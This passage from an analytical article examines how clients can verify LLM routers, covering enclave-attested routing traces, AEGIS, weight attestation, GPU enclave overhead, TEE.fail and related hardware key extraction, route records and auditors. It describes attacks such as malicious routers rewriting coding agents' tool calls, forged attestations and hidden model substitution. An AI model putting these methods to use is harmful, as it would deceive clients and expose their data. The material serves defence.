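where n_i is the number of input tokens, n_c the number of those that the provider had cached, and n_o the number of output tokens. Each λ is the price of that kind of token. Suppose a request has 2,000 input tokens, of which 500 were cached, and 800 output tokens. At prices of $3, $0.30 and $15, the charge is $0.01665, and a router that bills more has contradicted its own enclave. The token counts still come from the provider, so a provider that inflates them inflates the charge.

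The client computes the overlap of the two documents itself and checks the trace against it. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted the failed attempt at A from the record of a legitimate fallback but kept the answer from B. The client rejected the record because moving to B without a failure at A broke the contract.

An operator can still influence the route without tampering with the enclave. The operator's machine carries all the enclave's traffic, so it can hold back A's reply until the enclave registers a timeout and makes a permitted switch to B. The signed trace would accurately record a timeout at A and pass every check. If B were cheaper, the operator could save money this way on every query. Wang and Tian acknowledge that delays can trigger a permitted fallback but cannot add a new one. A client's best protection is to list only fallbacks it would accept using often.

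The trace also doesn't show that the model suited the question. If the contract lists both the specialist and the general model as starting routes, the record passes whichever model answers the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. The client could list only the specialist, but the client would then be doing the router's job of choosing the model. An operator could instead put a selection rule inside the enclave, such as VeriRouter's similarity search, and have the measured code check the index against a published hash. Wang and Tian don't test such a rule. The vectors in VeriRouter's test index would take up about 170 MB and fit in the 512 MiB that Wang and Tian's enclave had, but an index of ten million references would need about 31 GB.

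The record also weakens privacy. It includes hashes of the request and the answer, computed without a secret random number that would stop outsiders from testing guesses. If the operator, which stores these records, suspects that a client asked one of two questions and knows the other details that go into the hash, it can hash each question with those details and see which one matches.

### How far the tests go

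Wang and Tian report that their protections added 0.442 milliseconds of delay at the 95th percentile, compared with an ordinary gateway handling one request at a time. The added delay rose with the length of the answer, to 2.1 milliseconds when the provider sent it in 128 pieces. Peak capacity fell from 13,500 requests a second to 10,650.

Those figures come from software running on a single Apple computer, with a simulated provider and no enclave. They include encryption, contract checks and signing, but not the overhead of moving data in and out of an enclave. The live test ran 30 requests using AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud enclave service. All 30 succeeded, but each contract allowed only one route, so the researchers have tested fallback only against simulated providers.

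### AEGIS, an enclave that only relays

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* takes a narrower approach with its router, AEGIS. The enclave contains only the code that forwards requests and answers without changing them. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. A small program on the client's computer checks the enclave's attestation and sends the query only if the check succeeds.

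The operator's machine sends the enclave the name of a destination, and the enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of its measured code. The prototype's list has three approved destinations, so the operator can choose among them but can't send the text to a server of its own.

In the researchers' tests, all four malicious-router attacks described earlier (rewritten tool calls, misspelled package names, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of credentials) succeeded against an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked them all because the operator's machine handles only encrypted text. The encryption covers each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives, so a coding agent can act on a tool call as soon as the call is complete. If a signature covered the whole text instead, the agent would have to wait for the end of the answer.

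Because the enclave does so little, its trusted code is only 851 lines long. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative, which also selects providers and handles payments inside its enclave. Short code is easier to check. The researchers planted ten flaws in a small version of the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported any flaws in the clean version. The planted flaws were presumably easier to find than ones a dishonest operator would try to hide.

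AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and the client's checking program account for 2.0 milliseconds. The added time rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request because the data has to be encrypted and copied across more boundaries.

The design leaves several decisions with the untrusted operator or outside its scope:

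- **Accounts.** The operator's machine chooses which provider account to use and supplies its credentials. If a provider lets account holders view past requests, the operator could read the client's queries there.

- **Model selection.** The client names the model in its request, and the enclave passes the name on unchanged. AEGIS therefore doesn't cover routers that pick the model, and it can't add instructions to a request even when the client would permit them.

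- **Later hops.** One of the three destinations in the prototype is OpenRouter, which is itself a router. The enclave protects the text on its way there, but OpenRouter can then read and change it.

- **Sizes and timing.** The operator still sees how large each encrypted piece is and when it passes. The researchers cite an attack that reconstructs text from the lengths of successive tokens, and note that a router's operator is unusually well placed to carry it out. Padding each piece to a standard size would hide the lengths, but AEGIS doesn't do this.

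### Which weights the provider loaded

An attested router can show that a query went to a particular provider's address with a request for a particular model, but not what the provider did with it. If the specialist's provider runs a quantised copy to save money, Wang and Tian's enclave will still sign an accurate trace that names the specialist, and AEGIS will relay the copy's answer unchanged.

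The provider needs its own enclave to cover this, and the enclave must include the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Cai and colleagues favour this approach and note that someone must also publish hashes of the weights for clients to compare.

Ordinary attestation isn't enough to identify the model, because the hardware measures the code when the machine starts and the server loads the weights later. An operator could start the approved software and then give it a different model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models in enclaves, explains its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. The company divides the weight files into 4 KB blocks, builds a Merkle tree from their hashes, and puts the root in the boot settings, which the hardware measures. Whenever the server reads a block from disk, the operating system hashes it and checks it against the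 root. If a single bit is wrong, the read fails and the model doesn't load.

The measurement now covers the weights indirectly, because it commits the machine to code that can load only the files behind one particular root. A quantised copy has different files and therefore a different root, so attestation can expose substitutions that black-box audits and activation tests often miss. As with the weight commitments used in cryptographic proofs, anyone can check the root of an open model, but someone with access to a closed model's weights has to confirm that they belong to the named model.

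The check has little effect on speed once the server is running. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer, but a server usually does this once, when it starts. A router that keeps hundreds of rarely used models on disk and loads them on demand would incur this delay much more often. The hash tree added 0.8% to the size of the files.

### Chaining the router to the model server

A client that uses both kinds of enclave could verify each one itself, but it often doesn't know which model server will handle its query. The client can instead verify only the router's enclave, which then verifies the model server before forwarding anything. This is safe as long as the router's measurement covers the code that checks the model server, because the client then knows what the router requires of that server.

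Tinfoil runs such a chain. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the router's measured code includes a table that links each model name to a public repository of approved releases. For each server that offers to run a model, the router does the following:

1. It obtains the server's attestation and checks the hardware's signature.
2. It looks up the latest release in the model's repository, confirms that the release appears in a public log, and reads the measurement that the server should have.
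3. It compares the two measurements and excludes the server if they differ.
4. It records the server's encryption key and uses that key for every request it forwards there.

The router repeats these checks periodically. When the model server starts, it checks its own GPUs and shuts down if they aren't in confidential mode. A client that verifies the router therefore also relies on a check of the GPUs two steps away.

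The table ties a model to a repository rather than to one set of weights, so Tinfoil could publish a new release with different weights and the router would accept it without any change in the router's own measurement. The public log would record the release, but a client would notice only if it checked the log. The router publishes the release and measurement it currently accepts for each model, and it includes the name of the answering server in every response. A client that requires specific weights should compare the published measurement with one it has approved.

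A chain of attestation ends at the first provider that offers none. AEGIS can check only an ordinary web certificate when it connects to a provider such as OpenAI, and its designers leave attested connections to the next enclave for future work. Fallback can also break the chain, because if the router switches from an attested server to an ordinary one, the client gets an answer with no evidence about the weights. A client that needs this evidence for every query should have a contract that excludes such routes.

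Other companies offer parts of this arrangement. Cohere, which develops its own models, documents deployments in which software checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU before sending any data. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, which presents a competing system, lists attested gateways from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala Network, but classifies all three as systems that clients can check only after sending the query.

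In Tinfoil's chain, as in AEGIS, the client requests a model by name. Tinfoil's chain can therefore show that the specialist's weights answered the warfarin question, but the client had to know to request the specialist.

### What GPU enclaves cost

A GPU in confidential mode calculates as fast as usual, but encrypting the data sent between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs, causes delays. Recent measurements of the total slowdown range from under 1% to nearly 40%.

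*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of that range. On Nvidia's B200, each instruction that the processor sent to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 otherwise. Generating one token can take well over a hundred such instructions. In a simulated model that required 181 per step, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single instruction, the ratio fell to 1.04.

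With real models, well-tuned software lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, and standard software in unfavourable configurations lost 30% to 40%. Spreading a model over more GPUs increased the loss, because more data had to cross encrypted links. One large model lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they say Nvidia has reported similar results.

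Confidential mode caused a larger slowdown on older hardware with less tuning. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100, the previous generation of Nvidia's chip. In confidential mode, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger one. With confidential mode off, the same machine produced 17.7% more tokens per second with the smaller model and 21.1% more with the larger one. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% on an H100 in 2025, with a different model and 64 requests running at once, so the type of chip can't explain the whole difference.

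Even the largest of these slowdowns is small compared with that of cryptographic proofs, which can take dozens of times as long as the inference itself. A provider that lost 40% of its throughput would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs to handle the same traffic. The cost of those extra GPUs might cancel out what a client saves through routing, but the cost of a 3% loss would not.

### Attacks on the hardware

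Verification with trusted hardware adds little overhead, but it relies on secrets staying inside the enclave, and researchers have repeatedly extracted them. Several attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their sockets. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but an interposer can observe the encrypted data or redirect it.

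*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the deterministic memory encryption in current server processors. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who sees ciphertext repeat learns something about the data and, with enough observations, can work out a secret key. Earlier consumer chips avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. Giving servers that protection would require new hardware.

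TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in October 2025, works against the current generation of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors. In some cases, they extracted secret attestation-signing keys from fully updated machines.

Attacks on trusted hardware don't always require physical access, so physical security alone can't prevent them all. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack first gains control of the small security processor inside the chip, then reads out the secret seed from which the chip's attestation keys are derived.

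Intel considers physical attacks such as those using interposers out of scope for its products, and its 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, states that the new research doesn't change this position. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. SC Media also reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations.

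Security therefore depends partly on where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself, which is harder in a guarded data centre. An attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or in the operator's office. The paper proposes that organisations endorse their machines, so that the client also knows who is responsible for them. A router operator who rents an enclave from a large cloud company would have trouble reaching the hardware, but the client then has to trust the cloud company. Someone who runs a model server at home can reach the hardware easily, and some verification schemes are designed for open marketplaces where people do this.

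### If an attestation key leaks

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can run any program on an ordinary machine, without an enclave, and sign an attestation containing the measurement the client expects, the client's fresh challenge and an encryption key the attacker controls. The signature is valid, so every check in the attested session succeeds. According to the forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation that contained nonsensical measurements but still verified at Intel's highest level of trust. The public log doesn't prevent this kind of forgery, because the attacker can copy an approved measurement from it.

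The consequences depend on which machine the attacker impersonates. A fake router can read every query. It can also ignore the client's contract, send the warfarin question to a cheap model, and sign a trace showing that the specialist succeeded on the first attempt. A fake version of AEGIS could rewrite tool calls again. In both cases the client would see the same evidence as from an honest router.

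An attacker can impersonate a model server even when the router's enclave is genuine. The enclave checks the forged attestation, finds the right measurement and forwards the query. The attacker can then read the query and answer with any model, because nothing forces it to load the weights behind the published root. GPU attestation doesn't prevent this. According to The Hacker News, the TEE.fail researchers used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential mode and run AI workloads without any enclave protection.

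If a client accepts an attestation from any genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker who steals the signing key from one such chip can impersonate any service that uses that type. A client can reduce this risk by accepting only particular machines, or only those that a known organisation endorses. The theft also makes old records less useful as evidence, since a client can't tell a genuine trace from a forgery without proof that the trace existed before the theft. But the stolen key doesn't by itself decrypt earlier sessions, which used other keys.

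Evidence that doesn't depend on the enclave remains valid. If the specialist's provider signs its answers with a key it keeps outside the enclave, a fake router still can't alter an answer or put the specialist's name on another model's work. A zero-knowledge proof of model selection would also remain valid. But a provider's signature can't replace the whole trace, because it doesn't show whether the router tried A before B.

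## When the provider does the routing: route records, auditors and incentives

A provider's signature is good evidence against a dishonest router because a separate company issues it. But for many routed queries, the router and the provider are the same company, which chooses among the models it runs, answers with one of them and reports which one it used.

### Routing inside one company

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from several developers, offers routing as a feature. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a single endpoint that predicts how well each model in a family would answer a request, then sends the request to one of them. Since April 2025, customers have been able to choose any two models in a family and set the routing criterion, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025).

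The routing criterion is a difference in quality between the larger and smaller models' answers. AWS explains that an internal model predicts this difference for each prompt, so the router never compares the two answers. AWS also warns that the router is optimised only for English and can't adjust to performance data from the customer's own application.

Microsoft Foundry offers a similar router with Balanced, Cost and Quality settings. In April 2026, Schmalbach compared the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs and found no documented record of the route for individual answers in Foundry. Bedrock does return the name of the model it chose.

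A provider can also move a request to a different service tier while keeping the same model. OpenAI customers can pay for Priority processing, but if their traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may handle some requests as Standard. It then charges the Standard rate for those requests and marks the change in the response.

Safety checks can also trigger a switch between models. Several current Claude models include classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns a response marked as a refusal, with the policy area that caused it. API customers can opt in to an automatic retry on another model. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the API can retry it with Opus 4.8, and Anthropic annotates the response to tell the caller about the switch. In its own apps, Anthropic switches models automatically.

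A provider can also alter answers without switching models. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for guardrails that altered Fable 5's answers without notice when the company suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers had objected because hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and that Anthropic replaced the guardrails with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 itself wrote the altered answers, a certificate naming Fable 5 would have been accurate but would not have revealed the alteration.

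### What the signature still shows

Yao and colleagues assume that a provider signs only after the named model has processed the request it received. That signature is the only link between VeriRouter's two zero-knowledge proofs and the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose one company runs the router, the specialist medical model and the cheap general model. For the warfarin question, the company searches its index correctly and proves that the specialist is eligible. It also prepares a rewrite and proves that the rewrite is permitted. Then it runs the general model and signs the answer with the specialist's key, which it owns. Every check passes and the proofs are sound, but they don't show that the specialist produced the answer.

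The signature still prevents outsiders from altering the answer on its way to the client. It also proves that the company made its claim, so if an internal log later shows that the general model answered, the client has a signed false statement. But the client needs that log, or other evidence besides the signature, to know that the statement is false.

That evidence could come from attested hardware or a proof of inference. Black-box audits of closed models are much less effective here, because the developer's API supplies both the reference answers and the answers being tested. If a company served everyone a cheaper model from the start, both sets of answers would come from that model, and the audit would not detect the substitution.

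### What a route record contains

Schmalbach proposes that providers issue a route record, which he calls a route receipt, for each answer. The required fields cover:

- the version of the record format, identifiers for the record and the request, and the time;
- whether the model's name refers to a fixed version or to an alias that the company can point at a newer one;
- whether a fallback occurred, and whether a safety measure affected the answer;
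- the type of region that processed the request, and whether the answer is complete;
- which details the company has redacted.

Optional fields include the model requested, the model that ran, the service tier, the reasoning effort, the tools used, any shortening of the input and the chain of providers. Because the field for the model that ran is optional, a company could issue a valid record of a fallback without naming the model that took over. A client that cares about substitution would have to require that field.

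In Schmalbach's fictional example, a customer complains that a contract summary left out an exception. The software company had tested its product in March under the model name "contract-pro-latest". The route record shows that this name now refers to an April version and that no fallback or tier change occurred. Engineers can rule out those two causes and rerun the request on the March version.

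The same record looks different to different readers:

| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| End user | Short labels, such as "fallback used" or "web search used" |
| Developer | The model or its class, tools, completion status, and general reasons for a fallback or safety measure |
| Administrator | Fallback rates, changes of tier, regions, and patterns that suggest someone is probing the system |
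| Auditor | The full record where allowed, with the reasons for each redaction |

Schmalbach's record would omit the model's hidden reasoning, the router's scoring formulas and safety thresholds, and the layout of the infrastructure. Some of these are trade secrets, and publishing the thresholds would help attackers get around them. A company that hides a detail would have to mark the field as redacted and give a reason. Otherwise, a reader couldn't tell a hidden fallback from no fallback.

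All eight platforms and programs in his survey documented parts of such a record, but none offered a portable one that covered the whole route. The survey relied on documentation, so it doesn't show how often routes change in practice or whether the existing fields are accurate.

### From a declaration to evidence

A route record is a company's statement about its own conduct, and signing it doesn't make it true. To make the record verifiable, the company would have to tie it to the query with the client's fresh identifier and hashes of the request and answer. It would also have to commit to the record before any dispute, and supply independent evidence for what each field claims. The available evidence varies by field:

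| Claim in the record | Possible evidence | What the client must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist answered | Attested weights or a proof of inference | That the registered weights belong to the specialist |
| The rule permitted the specialist | A selection proof | That the rule is a good one |
| A safety classifier caused the fallback | A proof or attestation that the classifier gave this result | That the classifier's threshold is reasonable |
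| A timeout caused the fallback | A signed trace from an enclave | That the company didn't cause the timeout |

The last claim is especially weak when one company runs both the router and the model. In Wang and Tian's enclave design, a router operator has to delay a provider's reply to trigger a fallback. A company that also runs the model can instead give it too few machines, which causes genuine timeouts.

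Clients can make simpler checks for consistency. Anthropic publishes a list of permitted fallback models for each model that supports the feature. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records which model served each generation. A client could compare the two and flag any fallback that isn't on the list. This would catch a configuration error but not a deliberate lie, because both the list and the model's name come from Anthropic.

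### The auditor's job

Clients can't see the committed rule, so they rely on the auditor who endorses it. Yao and colleagues outline what the auditor should check:

1. The rule meets policy requirements. For example, it assigns suitable models to the reference queries, and the text banks contain no forbidden sponsored messages.
2. The private data reproduces the published commitments, so the auditor has inspected the same data that the router will use.
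3. The index is well formed. Each reference has a unique identifier and exactly one list of neighbours on each of its layers, and every neighbour exists.
4. The programs and keys that clients will use to check the proofs are the right ones.

The auditor then signs a hash of the whole public package. The third check matters because a malformed index could let the router influence searches undetected. If a reference had two lists of neighbours, the router could use whichever list led a given search to a cheap model, and either search would match the commitment.

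Checking the rule's quality takes much more work than checking its form. One person reading the 55,361 references in VeriRouter's test index at ten seconds each would need about 154 hours. If 1% of the labels were bad, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but the auditor would still have to recognise it.

Every update to the index needs a new endorsement. Yao and colleagues suggest recording endorsements in an append-only public log, so that the company can't quietly withdraw one or show different histories to different clients. To save time, the auditor could review only the entries that changed. Old endorsements also need to expire, because if two versions of the index were valid at once, the company could use whichever one permitted the cheaper model for each query.

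### Reducing trust in the auditor

The company has to trust the auditor with its private data, and clients have to trust the auditor's verdict. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for safety tests of models. The developer loads an encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement that binds the result to hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't prepare for them.

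Later, an enclave serving the model checks that it has loaded the audited version. With each answer, it returns an attestation that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer. When one company both routes the queries and serves the models, the attestation would also supply the missing evidence about which model ran.

Schnabl and colleagues tested models, not routing rules, but the same steps could work for a router's index. The auditor's program might run 1,000 medical questions through the index and report how many made the specialist eligible. The enclave would also recompute the router's commitment, so clients could match the result to the rule in use.

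The prototype was slow because it ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 for normal service on a graphics processor. Similar processors without an enclave cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues think that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the cost to about five times that of normal service. Testing an index should cost far less because it involves searching vectors instead of generating text.

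Clients still have to trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This protects the result but makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one of the machines could expose the model and the questions.

The enclave also cannot judge whether the questions were good. An auditor paid by the company might choose easy ones, and if the questions stayed secret, outsiders couldn't tell. A regulator with access to the questions could check that they match the published hash.

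### When the endorsed rule favours cheap models

If an auditor endorses a biased rule, every later proof will confirm that the company followed it. Suppose a company labels half of its medical references with the general model, and the auditor accepts its claim that the model is good enough. The warfarin question can then go to the general model on any day, with a valid selection proof and an honest signature.

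The bias may also be in a prediction rather than a label. A customer might allow the smaller model whenever its predicted quality is within 5 points of the larger model's. If the company's predictor overrates the smaller model by 5 points, the router will use that model even when the true gap is 10 points, and each decision will still comply with the customer's setting.

An auditor can look for this by comparing predictions with graded answers and by testing the whole router against a simple baseline that costs the same. The six commercial routers described earlier failed the baseline test.

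Whether the provider's routing is biased toward cheap or expensive models depends on how it charges. With a flat subscription, the provider keeps whatever it saves by using a cheaper model. If it charges for each token at the price of the model used, it may earn more by sending easy queries to an expensive model. An auditor who looked only for queries wrongly sent to cheap models would miss this second bias.

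### Will providers cooperate?

Many of these defences need the provider to do something new. Yao and colleagues expect providers to register keys and sign responses to protect their reputations. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* argues instead that clients and router operators can't count on providers to add new interfaces or infrastructure for them, so the AEGIS design requires no changes from the provider.

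Providers have reason to cooperate mainly because signing costs little and serves their own interests. At the speed measured for VeriRouter's certificates, signing a million responses would take about an hour of processor time, which would cost roughly 4 cents at the price assumed earlier. Luo and colleagues add that a provider can start alone, with one pair of keys and one signature per response. When a reseller passes off a small open model as GPT-5, OpenAI's reputation suffers, and a missing signature would expose the fake.

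Even so, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls, so the obstacle must be something other than computing power. A provider that signs has to guard its keys, deal with customers whose checks fail and answer for every statement it signs. Much of the benefit goes to people who buy through routers, including resellers the provider may not want to help.

Providers disclose routing details when they have a financial reason to or face public criticism. OpenAI's tier field explains the customer's bill. When Fable 5 refuses a request on Bedrock, the customer can get a one-time token that avoids a double charge on the retry, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. Anthropic made its hidden guardrails visible after researchers complained. These cases support the argument from reputation, but in each one the client received a declaration it could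 not verify.

The argument is also much weaker when the provider does the routing. A signature protects a provider's reputation when someone else's router substitutes a model, but when the provider's own router does it, the signature only creates evidence against the provider. AEGIS doesn't help either, because it assumes an honest provider. Both sides of the dispute discuss independent routers, and neither offers a way to verify a company's internal routing without its cooperation.

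Payment rules might give providers a reason to be honest. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* models a user who divides T queries among several providers, any of which may substitute a cheaper model or pad its answers to raise the bill. It proves that a suitable mechanism makes honesty approximately the best strategy, with an error that grows more slowly than T, so the error per query shrinks as T grows. The mechanism needs competing providers, which a client can find when several companies host an open model. A company that is the only source of a closed model faces less pressure to be honest.

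### Who pays, and who can start

Who bears the burden of verification depends on the method. AEGIS requires the router's operator to run the enclave and clients to install a checking program. Schmalbach expects route records to require new logging, access controls, storage rules and customer support from providers, although many of the fields already exist. Attested model servers reduce a provider's throughput. Private rules need an auditor, whom the company would normally pay unless large customers or a regulator commissioned the work.

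A provider gains little by signing before clients check signatures, and clients have no reason to install a checker before providers sign. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (ICML 2026) proposes building defences from existing mechanisms and introducing them in phases, each of which immediately benefits those who adopt it. The paper reports that a prototype that works with LiteLLM kept the router useful and improved users' privacy with acceptable overhead.

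A phased approach suits independent routers because a privacy improvement can attract clients before any provider takes part. A company that routes among its own models would have to open its operations to outside scrutiny, and its customers would benefit first. Large customers are best placed to demand this, since they could make named models, attested servers and an audited routing rule conditions of a contract, and pay more if necessary. Someone asking a chatbot about warfarin can't negotiate such terms and will usually have to trust the company about which model answered.
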